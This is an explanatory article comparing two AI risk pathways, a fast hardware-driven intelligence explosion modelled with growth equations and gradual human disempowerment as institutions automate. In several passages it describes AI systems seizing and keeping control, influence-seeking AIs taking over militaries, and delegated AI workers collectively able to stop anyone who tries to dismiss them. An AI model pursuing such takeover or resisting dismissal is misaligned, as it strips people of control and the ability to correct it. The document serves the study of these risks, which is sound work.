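# Fast hardware-driven intelligence explosion and gradual institutional erosion as AI pathways

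## What the two pathways are and how they differ

Many researchers who study the long-run risks of artificial intelligence worry that people will permanently lose control of AI systems, or of the societies those systems help to run, but they disagree about how this would happen. Some expect a short burst of progress, driven by computer hardware, in which AI far surpasses human ability before anyone can respond. Others think it could happen without such a burst, as people hand over work and decisions piece by piece, usually for sensible reasons, until they no longer control the economy or the state.

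In the fast account, the world has, or can soon build, a great many chips suited to AI. A developer produces software that does research about as well as a skilled person and runs many copies of it to improve AI. This produces better systems, which improve AI faster still. Within months or a few years, the newest systems can out-plan and out-invent every human organisation. If their aims differ from what their makers intended, they can take control and keep it.

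The gradual account starts with ordinary commerce. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at one job after another. Firms that replace staff with AI undercut firms that do not, and government offices, armies and media companies face similar pressure. People make fewer decisions, and institutions depend less on human work, so strikes, votes and purchases have less influence. The institutions keep functioning, but people have less and less say in what those institutions do, and by the time they want to reverse the change, they lack the means to do it.

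### Compute, explosion and takeoff

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Better software gets more out of the same chips, so forecasters also use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a company doubles its chips and its software becomes five times as efficient, its effective compute rises tenfold, or by one order of magnitude.

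The idea that AI could speed up its own development goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". People who quote this line often leave out Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Even so, the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

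In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's argument in three steps: AI will reach human level, soon after it will surpass the most intelligent human, and soon after that it will be at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only if no "defeater" intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop. Chalmers took "soon after" to mean within decades, so Good's argument does not by itself show that an intelligence explosion would take only months.

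Hardware is one thing that could supply the speed. Chalmers separated Good's argument from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose that processors double in speed with every two years of design work, and that human-level AI systems take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three:

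2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years the series would complete infinitely many doublings, although physical limits would stop it well before that. The two explosions are logically independent, because machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse. Writers now use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, for any very rapid AI progress caused by AI systems improving their successors.

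Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 6*, gives his classes: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The fast pathway is therefore mostly "moderate" by Bostrom's measure. Bostrom modelled the speed as a ratio:

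rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which the AI itself begins to supply most of the effort. Other writers, including Paul Christiano, date the start of takeoff earlier, when AI is still below human level but already speeding up research. Two people can therefore disagree about whether takeoff is slow only because they disagree about when it began.

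### Two meanings of "hardware-driven"

A fast explosion can be hardware-driven because chips are already waiting for the software, or because AI speeds up the making of chips.

The waiting chips are called a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a short reference page, defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software for them is developed. As soon as one such system existed, there would probably be many. If the software instead arrived while hardware was still expensive, powerful AI would at first be rare and costly.

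*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) uses the idea of a "computing overhang" to explain why the change from human to machine control might be sudden. In this scenario, computing power keeps getting cheaper while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find. Once somebody finds them, AIs copy themselves across the existing machines and soon outnumber people, perhaps thinking thousands or millions of times faster. The paper lists a separate cause of suddenness in self-improvement, which makes AI systems better rather than more numerous or faster.

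Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had already used the phrase in a passage that appears in the blog post *future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011). He argued that each year without the algorithm adds to the hardware that will be ready when it comes. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), by Anders Sandberg, outlines a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, in which they argued that an early explosion would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. Delay in AI software could therefore make the eventual jump larger if chips kept accumulating in the meantime.

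The term has since taken on several meanings. Some people mean only that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI, which is uninformative without specifying how efficient the software is, because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods. Others mean that developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs, or that one or two insights would let someone build human-level AI with far less compute than the largest runs so far. These conditions differ from having spare hardware to run many copies of a system. For example, a company might be able to multiply its training budget by ten even if there were no spare chips for running millions of copies. The AI Impacts sense matters most for the fast pathway because it concerns how many systems could be at work soon after a breakthrough.

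In an overhang, software triggers the jump and the amount of available hardware determines its size. Suppose, for illustration, that one AI researcher working at human speed needs ten H100-equivalents. On the day the software was ready, a developer with ten thousand H100-equivalents could run a thousand researchers, and a developer with ten million could run a million with the same program. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* observed that an overhang can be used only once. After all the chips are running at capacity, further growth has to come from better software or from more and better chips.

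"Hardware-driven explosion" can refer to an abrupt jump on existing chips, but it can also refer to an industrial build-up that takes years to gather speed. The research organisation Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed its own progress: better programs, better chips and more chips. In the chip technology and chip production loops, AI helps to design or build chips, which then run more or better AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the time for one turn of a loop at about three months for training a new leading model, many months for getting a new chip design into factories and printing a stock of chips, and years for building new factories. An explosion that needs all three loops would be the least sudden kind, and could begin at about the pace of AI progress in the early 2020s.

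### The gradual account

Institutional erosion is the weakening of the ways people steer economies, states and culture. The AI alignment researcher Christiano (2019) gave an early and influential version of the idea in *What failure looks like*. The essay describes a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning keeps getting better at goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, while human reasoning about what people actually want loses its power to shape events. The essay's other half adds AI systems that seek influence for themselves and may end this gradual decline in a sudden breakdown.

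In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) framed the contrast as two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact, weakening society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with an imagined 2040 in which manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and mass unemployment make one another worse. The hypotheses differ more in causal structure than in speed; the graph contrasting them has no units on its time axis.

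In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that steady improvements in AI, with no coordinated power-seeking by any system, could bring an effectively permanent loss of human influence, because economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they needed them. This path doesn't require the final shock that breaks a fragile society in Kasirzadeh's account, and the economy might thrive by the usual measures throughout. One statistic that could show the change is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, which Kulveit and colleagues put at around 60% in the United States for more than a century.

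AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean how far a single AI system does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to institutions, so an economy is aligned to the degree that it produces what people want. They regard aligning individual systems as insufficient because every AI system in a company could follow its instructions faithfully while the economy as a whole drifted away from human interests.

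### The pathways compared

| | Fast, hardware-driven explosion | Gradual institutional erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months to a few years; abrupt with an overhang, slower at first if factories must come first | No fixed pace; Kasirzadeh's scenario runs from the late 2020s to 2040 |
| Driver | AI systems improve AI, on a large stock of chips or a growing one | Competition rewards those who replace people with AI |
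| Who gains power | Owners of the leading AI systems and chips, then possibly the systems themselves; Forethought expects a wider spread of power if the chip industry and its suppliers must take part | Early adopters among firms and states, then networks of AI systems that nobody fully directs |
| Must any AI seek power? | Yes in the usual takeover story; no if a small group of people uses obedient AI to seize control | No, according to Kulveit and colleagues |
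| Warning | Little time; the first signs may appear inside a few companies | Years of signs, each open to an innocent reading |
| When the loss becomes irreversible | When AI systems can defeat any attempt to stop them | When people can no longer do without the systems or override them, perhaps with no visible event |

Some of these contrasts are less sharp than they look in a table. The gradual story can still end in force. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Shulman complained that its wording led readers to imagine a future without robot armies. Christiano agreed that if the influence-seeking half of his story comes true, AI control of the military is a central part of it. He also conceded that the slow phase might look brief from outside, perhaps about a year, because he expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before an intelligence explosion.

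People may recognise the danger on the fast pathway but have no time to act, whereas on the gradual pathway they may have time but never agree that there is a danger. Christiano thought there might be no single point at which people broadly agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while. He added that a society good at catching small AI failures might never see a medium-sized one that would shock it into a serious response.

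Christiano later described how delegation can become irreversible without any dramatic act. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined people handing their work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs would together be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to dismiss them. On this view, people lose control when they delegate the work, even if nobody tries to dismiss the AIs until years later.

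A slow takeoff differs from gradual disempowerment because the first describes how fast AI progresses and the second describes how people lose control. Capabilities could rise over decades and still end in a sudden seizure of power, or they could jump in a year while people gave up control through ordinary contracts and appointments. Both pathways could also occur, with eroded institutions leaving society less able to withstand an intelligence explosion. Wei Dai, another commenter on Christiano's essay, objected that a large hardware overhang would keep a sudden takeover plausible, but Christiano treated the overhang as a factor that would worsen his own scenario.

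Neither pathway might happen. Progress could stall, governments could restrain it, or people could keep both AI systems and institutions answerable to them. Christiano, who did much to popularise the gradual story, wrote in the same discussion that his median expectation was that people would align AI systems well enough to avoid catastrophe.

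## Growth models of an explosion driven by hardware

AI that helps with AI research speeds up progress, but improvements also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. To compare these two effects, researchers have adapted growth models that economists built to explain how new ideas make economies grow. The models show what has to be true for progress to keep accelerating and where chips would limit it, but not when an explosion would happen.

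### The growth equation

Let A measure how good AI is, on some numerical scale, and let Ȧ be the rate at which A rises. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that many recent models share:

Ȧ = kA^r

Here k sets the overall pace, and r is how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. At r = 0, progress keeps the same pace however good AI gets, so A rises in a straight line. At r = ½, AI that is four times as good improves only twice as fast, and A grows roughly with the square of time. At r = 1, the rate of improvement is proportional to A, so A grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time.

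When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The time needed to go from A to 2A is proportional to A^(1−r), so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one. At r = 2 that factor is one half. If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes three months and the one after that six weeks, and infinitely many doublings fit into one year. On a graph, the curve passes every finite height before the one-year mark, where it has a vertical asymptote, which mathematicians call a singularity.

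Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely good. The model is useful if its curve fits a long stretch of growth before other factors take over. World population followed such a curve for a long time. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives the times for successive doublings from about 200 million people in the year 0: 1,100 years, then 660, 140, 60 and 40. More people meant more inventors as well as more farmers. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* (80,000 Hours) attributes the steady economic growth of the past hundred years to population no longer growing in line with the economy. People chose to have fewer children, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier curve.

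### How AI labour could push r above 1

The usual reason to expect r below 1 is that ideas get harder to find. The economist Charles Jones put this into an equation in 1995, and several recent models of AI progress begin with it:

Ȧ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. β is greater than zero and reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge builds up. The exponent on A is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so percentage growth slows down if the number of researchers stays the same. Jones's explanation was that technology rose exponentially because the population kept growing too.

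With AI, better software can supply more researchers. Let A now be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research it does per unit of compute, and let C be the compute that runs it. Research labour is then L = CA, because doubling the efficiency lets the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

Ȧ = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

so r = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. Take λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5 for illustration. A fixed staff of people gives an exponent of 0.5, and progress slows in percentage terms. A staff of AI systems on a fixed set of chips gives 1.3, and the curve heads for a vertical asymptote. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases.

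A fixed stock of chips affects only the constant at the front, δC^λ, so in this model a hardware overhang changes the speed of an explosion but not whether one happens. With λ = 0.8, ten times as many chips make research about 6.3 times as fast. The asymptote then arrives 6.3 times sooner if r is above 1. If r is below 1, the extra chips produce a burst of progress that fades. Once AI also designs or builds chips, C rises along with A and adds to the exponent.

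*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) works through a toy case with a fixed stock of chips. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, and each later one takes half as many again as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and their total time never exceeds eight months, however many follow. Progress speeds up only when each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the one before.

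Eth and Davidson summarise this balance with the returns to research, the number of times the software doubles when cumulative research doubles. They also call this number r, but it is not the exponent in the equation above. The returns equal λ/β in Jones's equation, so the illustrative values above give returns of 1.6 and an exponent of 1.3. Both numbers pass 1 when λ = β.

Progress can be fast even when returns are below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that software first doubles in a month. With returns of 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. They think this might be similar to the rate at which leading AI systems were already improving, although in their scenario AI could already do all AI research. With returns of 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If returns stayed at 3, the whole series of doublings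 would finish in under three months.

### The software, chip technology and chip production loops

Forethought applies the same reasoning to each of its three loops. Its estimates, which the authors call very rough, are as follows.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay in one turn | Chance that progress accelerates, this loop alone | Chance with the loops above included | Room before physical limits |
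|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a leading model | 50% | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to fit new technology into factories, then many months to print chips | 65% | 75% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining and transport | Years to build a factory | 80% | 90% | 5 orders of magnitude |

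The delays are averages over different activities. Developers can improve a finished model in much less than three months, for instance by fine-tuning it. Factories can begin printing a new chip design within weeks, but at the growth rates of the early 2020s they would need about a year to print as many AI chips as already existed. Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect data on it from their own staff. Chip research is also mostly thinking, but much of the knowledge passes from expert to apprentice inside other companies, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Factory work would come last because it needs capable robots.

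For software, the 50% comes from returns close to 1. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates from the research group Epoch of 1.4 for training image-recognition systems, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for another class of problem-solving programs. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, after adjusting for gains in capability and limited compute. Eth and Davidson suggest 0.5 to 2. They add that past data may overstate the strength of the software loop, because researchers had more chips every year and could pick the easy improvements that each new scale made possible. On a fixed stock of chips, those improvements would run out.

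Chip technology has a better record. According to 80,000 Hours, research effort on semiconductors rose 18-fold after 1971, while the number of transistors on a chip rose about a millionfold by 2011. Output therefore doubled roughly twenty times while effort doubled about four times, which gives returns of about 5. Davidson and colleagues also start from 5. They cut it to 3 because thinking is only part of chip research, double it to 6 because better chips also allow developers to train more capable AI, and then cut it to 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. Their confidence is 65%, lower than an estimate of 4 might seem to justify, because they make a further reduction in deference to experts who think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits.

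The argument for chip production hardly depends on research. If robots can build everything needed to make robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as much, which gives returns of 1. Any improvement that the growing workforce makes to robot technology raises returns above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower returns again, although Davidson and colleagues think that innovation has historically more than made up for shortages. The first doublings would still be slow. In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that with current physical technology and abundant AI labour, the number of self-replicating robots would take on the order of a year to double.

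80,000 Hours describes another hardware feedback loop, driven by sales. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of an office worker. Its owner might earn $20 or even $200 an hour from it and spend the money on more chips, which do more paid work and train better models. This loop could run for some time without AI chip designers or robot builders, as long as customers keep paying. It would stall if another chip earned less than it cost, which could happen once people had all the disembodied intelligence they could use. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this loop stronger than the evidence for the software loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same link, in which higher output pays for compute and data that might otherwise run short.

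The loops reinforce one another. In Davidson and colleagues' model their returns add up, so software returns of 0.6 and chip technology returns of 0.7 are each too low to sustain acceleration alone, but together they are enough. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), by the roboticist Moravec, describes a similar effect. It assumes that computers produce new knowledge at a rate proportional to their total computing power. If that power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. But if the power of each computer and the number of computers each rise in proportion to knowledge, total power rises with the square of knowledge and the growth curve has a singularity. These two effects correspond closely to better chips and more chips.

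Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software and chip technology together accelerate at 75%, and the chance for all three loops at 90%. These estimates are below the minimums of 82% and 96% that the table's figures would imply if the loops were statistically independent, because the loops could fail for the same reason. All three are weaker if more intelligence does little for research, and both chip loops are weaker if more compute does little for intelligence.

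### How much room there is before physical limits

Acceleration matters less if progress soon reaches its limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much further each feedback loop could drive progress.

For software, Forethought compares AI training with human learning. A person's brain performs perhaps 10^24 basic operations over a lifetime of learning. If the first AI to match top humans took 10^29 operations to train, it would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. The brain is unlikely to be the limit, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to work with biological materials. Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for this, which gives a total of 9 to 15, and uses the midpoint of 12.

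Energy efficiency limits how far chip technology can improve. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. If each operation requires about ten erasures, a chip could perform at most about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about six orders of magnitude more than the roughly 10^13 achieved at the time of the estimate. The present kind of chip can gain only about two of those six orders of magnitude. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate its remaining improvement at 50-fold to 1,000-fold in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*. The other four orders of magnitude would require a technology that nobody has yet built.

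For chip production, Forethought assumes that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise a hundredfold, from a few tenths of a percent at most, and that solar power on Earth could increase total energy use about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give chips 300,000 times as much energy, or about five orders of magnitude more. Capturing all of the sun's output would add another nine orders of magnitude.

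The software loop alone would have room for about 12 orders of magnitude of growth. Adding better chips raises the total to about 18, and adding more chips raises it to about 23. Forethought equates three orders of magnitude with one step like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so the software loop would allow about four such steps. The software figure is the least certain because it rests on comparing an operation in a chip with one in a brain.

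### Why the most reliable loops are the slowest to start

The chip feedback loops are the most likely to accelerate, but they have the longest delays. A sudden explosion therefore needs either a strong software loop or a large stock of existing hardware. If software cannot sustain the acceleration on existing chips, further acceleration has to wait for factories to make more.

Forethought roughly estimates that, leaving human obstacles aside, progress would accelerate in about 90% of cases. In 50% of all cases, the software loop would be strong enough alone. In another 40%, progress would accelerate only once AI was also improving or making chips, so the start would be slower.

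Forethought describes three scenarios it finds fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate, even together. Progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up as robots build more factories, until effective compute doubles every few months or faster. In the bumpy scenario, AI rapidly improves its own software by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down. Chip-driven explosions follow and start slowly. In the rapid scenario, software improves by six or more orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to design chips and build factories much faster. The chip loops then take over before anyone notices a slowdown.

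Only the rapid scenario closely resembles the fast pathway. The gradual one could take long enough for institutions to erode. 80,000 Hours reports a similar split among researchers. Those who expect a software explosion lasting 3 to 12 months worry most about a sudden loss of control or a concentration of power, while those who expect chips and robots to drive growth over 5 to 20 years worry most about gradual disempowerment.

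### Why each turn of the loop must get shorter

AI improves in steps, though the growth equation treats improvement as continuous. A company trains a model, uses it to design the next one, and then has to train that one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, by analogy with populations and epidemics, and shows that it changes which kinds of growth are possible.

Suppose that each turn takes six months and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 in two and a half years. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date. In the continuous version of the same rule, Ȧ = A² with time measured in six-month units, A goes to infinity as time approaches six months, when the stepped version has just reached 2.

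The difference comes from counting turns. If a turn always takes six months, only a finite number of turns fit between now and any given date, and each one adds a finite amount. For A to pass every finite level by some date, AI would have to go round the loop infinitely many times before then. That is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, and does so quickly enough for all the turns together to take a finite time. Writing T_n for the length of turn n and ΔA_n for the gain it brings, Ord's theorem says that growth has a singularity exactly when

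ΣT_n is finite and ΣΔA_n is infinite.

Even very large gains per turn cannot produce a singularity if the turns don't shorten fast enough. If turn n takes 1/n years, the total time is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit, so A stays finite at any given date even if each turn multiplies it by 2^A. If turn n takes 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many turns fit into about 100 years, and A reaches a singularity even if each turn adds only 1/n to it. Growth toward a singularity in this sense might therefore be slower than ordinary technological progress for decades, which is a reason not to treat the word as a measure of danger.

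The speed explosion that Chalmers took from Solomonoff meets Ord's condition, since its doublings of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on all fit into four years. If factories need at least six months to adopt a new process and print chips, no doubling can take less time than that. The first doubling would then take 2 years, the second 1 year, and every later one 6 months.

| Time since AI took over the design work | A doubling every 2 years, as before AI | Each doubling takes half as long | The same, with a six-month floor |
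|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 2 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.5 years | 2 times | 8 times | 8 times |
| 4 years | 4 times | No limit | 16 times |
| 6 years | 8 times | – | 256 times |

The table counts only completed doublings. Up to three and a half years, the speeds are the same with or without a floor. By year 4, the floor has reduced an infinite gain to four doublings, or 16 times, and by year 6 there have been eight doublings, or 256 times. Once the floor is reached, growth is exponential, with speed quadrupling every year. Even with the floor, there is 32 times as much progress by year 6 as the old two-year doublings would have brought.

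This series simplifies the model in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, which assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that the rate of improvement was proportional to the size of the computer science community, human and artificial. If one year's spending bought enough computing power, at the starting price, to match the entire human community, the equations reached infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending they took about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. In this model, cutting investment a hundredfold makes the explosion take less than five times as long, because falling prices offset most of the cut. Solomonoff regarded the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, and instead predicted a growth factor of at least 100 within the 11 years.

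Smooth models also allow super-exponential growth without an asymptote, but only in a narrow range. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that any exponent even slightly above 1 gives a singularity, although it may be far off. Multiplying A by a term that grows with its logarithm instead gives a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially, with no singularity. Ord suggests this might arise if there are A AI researchers and each becomes more productive in proportion to log A because researchers learn from one another, which gives Ȧ = kA log A. In stepped models, super-exponential growth without an asymptote is more common. It results whenever gains per turn rise faster than in proportion to A but turns cannot become arbitrarily short.

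Rising monthly growth rates do not necessarily lead to a singularity. If AI improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and this pattern continued for a year, A would multiply about 310 times, but its growth would have no vertical asymptote. Falling doubling times are not enough either, because a doubling time depends on both the length of a turn and its yield. Forethought uses fruit flies to show how fast physical things can reproduce. With plentiful food, two flies can become about 200 adults in eight days, which means that the population doubles in little more than a day. But each generation still takes about a week, and even with unlimited food the population would grow only exponentially.

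Eth and Davidson argue that training time need not set a fixed minimum for each cycle of the software loop, because developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, infinitely many runs fit into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into eight months. Shortening the runs would leave less of each gain for making models better, and neither Ord nor Eth and Davidson expect runs to keep getting shorter indefinitely.

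The floor is probably much higher for hardware. Ord's examples of loops range from seconds, for rewriting the program around a model, to decades, for designing a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system and would soon run out of gains if the rest stayed the same. AI might shorten the two years it takes to build a factory, but people or robots would still have to pour concrete and install and test machines. Ord's result therefore counts most against a singularity that depends on chip production.

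Ord considers the following sequence quite plausible. Human research first improves AI exponentially. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens each cycle of improvement, so the growth rate itself rises. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and it later levels off as AI approaches some ceiling. In this sequence, the growth rate stops rising well before AI reaches its limits.

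This makes a vertical asymptote less likely, but it doesn't make AI progress safe. If AI only made research a constant ten times as fast, the world would still get a decade of progress every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines an "intelligence explosion" as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Under that definition, a minimum generation time rules out an explosion in any measure that rises by a finite amount each generation. Under the looser definition, an explosion could still be over within a few years. The looser definition matters more for loss of control, since people could lose control of AI long before its abilities became infinite.

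### What the models leave out

Forethought deliberately excludes human obstacles such as regulation and conflict from its probabilities, so it puts the overall chance of acceleration lower. A government could limit the size of training runs or refuse permits for factories. A war could destroy chip plants, or push governments into building more. Public reaction could also hold growth near the boundary between explosion and fizzle. Eth and Davidson compare this with COVID-19, when many countries imposed restrictions as infections rose and dropped them as infections fell, which kept the spread roughly level for long periods. These equations describe how quickly capability grows, which is one ingredient of a takeover but not sufficient for it. They have no variable for what AI systems aim at or who commands them.

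The simplest version of the equation also assumes that research needs only labour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that research also needs compute for experiments and data for training, and that a shortage of either may slow software progress. In that case, a million AI researchers on a fixed set of chips might spend much of their time waiting for results. The software loop would then depend more on new hardware than the derivation above implies.

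A deeper problem is that A in the derivation stands for efficiency, not intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", because the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that such a model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher behind OpenAI's early GPT models. The paper distinguishes capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) from efficiency (how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of compute). More copies do not help with any tasks that remain beyond AI.

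The labour model can also underestimate what AI can do. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could always choose to work on making AI more intelligent when that was more productive. Solomonoff added in an afterthought that a machine with n times the capacity of another should be much more than n times as productive in science, because its parts would share ideas far more fully than people can in words. Counting copies overstates what AI can do while it still lacks some essential research skill, but probably understates it once AI has all of them.

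Researchers have no agreed scale for intelligence either, and the choice of scale affects what growth looks like. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating system. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially over the same period. Whether progress counts as faster than exponential can therefore depend on the units, although switching between a measure and its logarithm does not create or remove a singularity. Other measures can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. The evaluation organisation METR rates AI by the length of task it can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Ord notes that an infinite score would mean only that a system never fails at the kind of task in the test. It could still learn slowly or lack originality.

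Better measurement would only partly solve this. Whether growth has a singularity depends on the curve's whole future course, so recent returns above 1 are evidence for an explosion but cannot confirm one, and returns below 1 cannot rule one out. Measurements of AI progress are also noisy, and near the boundary small numerical differences lead to very different outcomes. Ord suggests governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models and for the reinforcement learning that follows.

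## Arguments that institutions could lose control without a takeover

The gradual account requires AI that can do most human work at a competitive price, and firms and governments that choose to use it. It does not require AI progress to accelerate. Kulveit and colleagues divide their case into six claims.

### The argument in six claims

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
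2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They steer them explicitly, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
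5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can cause drift in the others.
6. If they all drift far enough, people permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. This would be an existential catastrophe and could end in extinction.

Implicit influence is less familiar, partly because every large society has always had it. A government that wants to jail its critics needs police officers to arrest them and guards to hold them, and some of those people will refuse, leak information or work slowly. A company that wants to make a dangerous product needs engineers willing to build it. Nobody designed these checks, but they disappear if AI does the work of the officers, guards and engineers.

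The third claim is the easiest to doubt. People who lose their jobs can still vote, so a reader could accept the first two claims and still expect elections to work in an automated economy. The argument therefore holds only if votes and other explicit controls depend on people being useful.

### Wages, customers and delegated decisions

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and displaced workers moved to other tasks. AI could also take the jobs those workers would move to, in which case wages would stop being people's main source of income.

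Customers would then lose influence too. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital. AI then doubles total income to 200, but total wages fall to 10. Workers' share drops from 60% to 5%, so firms have much less reason to produce what workers want. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect companies in such an economy to trade mostly with one another and with governments. Energy companies and landlords would prosper, while cafés would lose their customers.

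Managers would also hand over decisions to AI. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work slightly better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee. Most firms would start by hiring fewer junior employees. A recession or a bad quarter would then give them a reason for layoffs, and better systems would take over middle management. In a few firms, the board might eventually replace the chief executive with AI, a step that Drago and Laine call their most speculative. They also expect regulation, unions and the value of personal relationships to slow the process in some industries. But firms that hold back for long risk losing business to competitors that adopt AI sooner.

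### Taxes, force and law

Drago and Laine's main argument is about the state. They say powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power, through votes or revolt. Schools, courts and roads make citizens more productive, so a government that pays for them gets some of the money back. If AI produces most of the income, that return disappears. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of states that live on oil or minerals to neglect their citizens.

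Parents may well keep wanting human teachers, as a common objection to this argument holds, but a government that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to pay for schools, and parents without wages cannot pay for them either. A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but Drago and Laine worry that a government that did this would fall behind rival states that spent the money on more AI.

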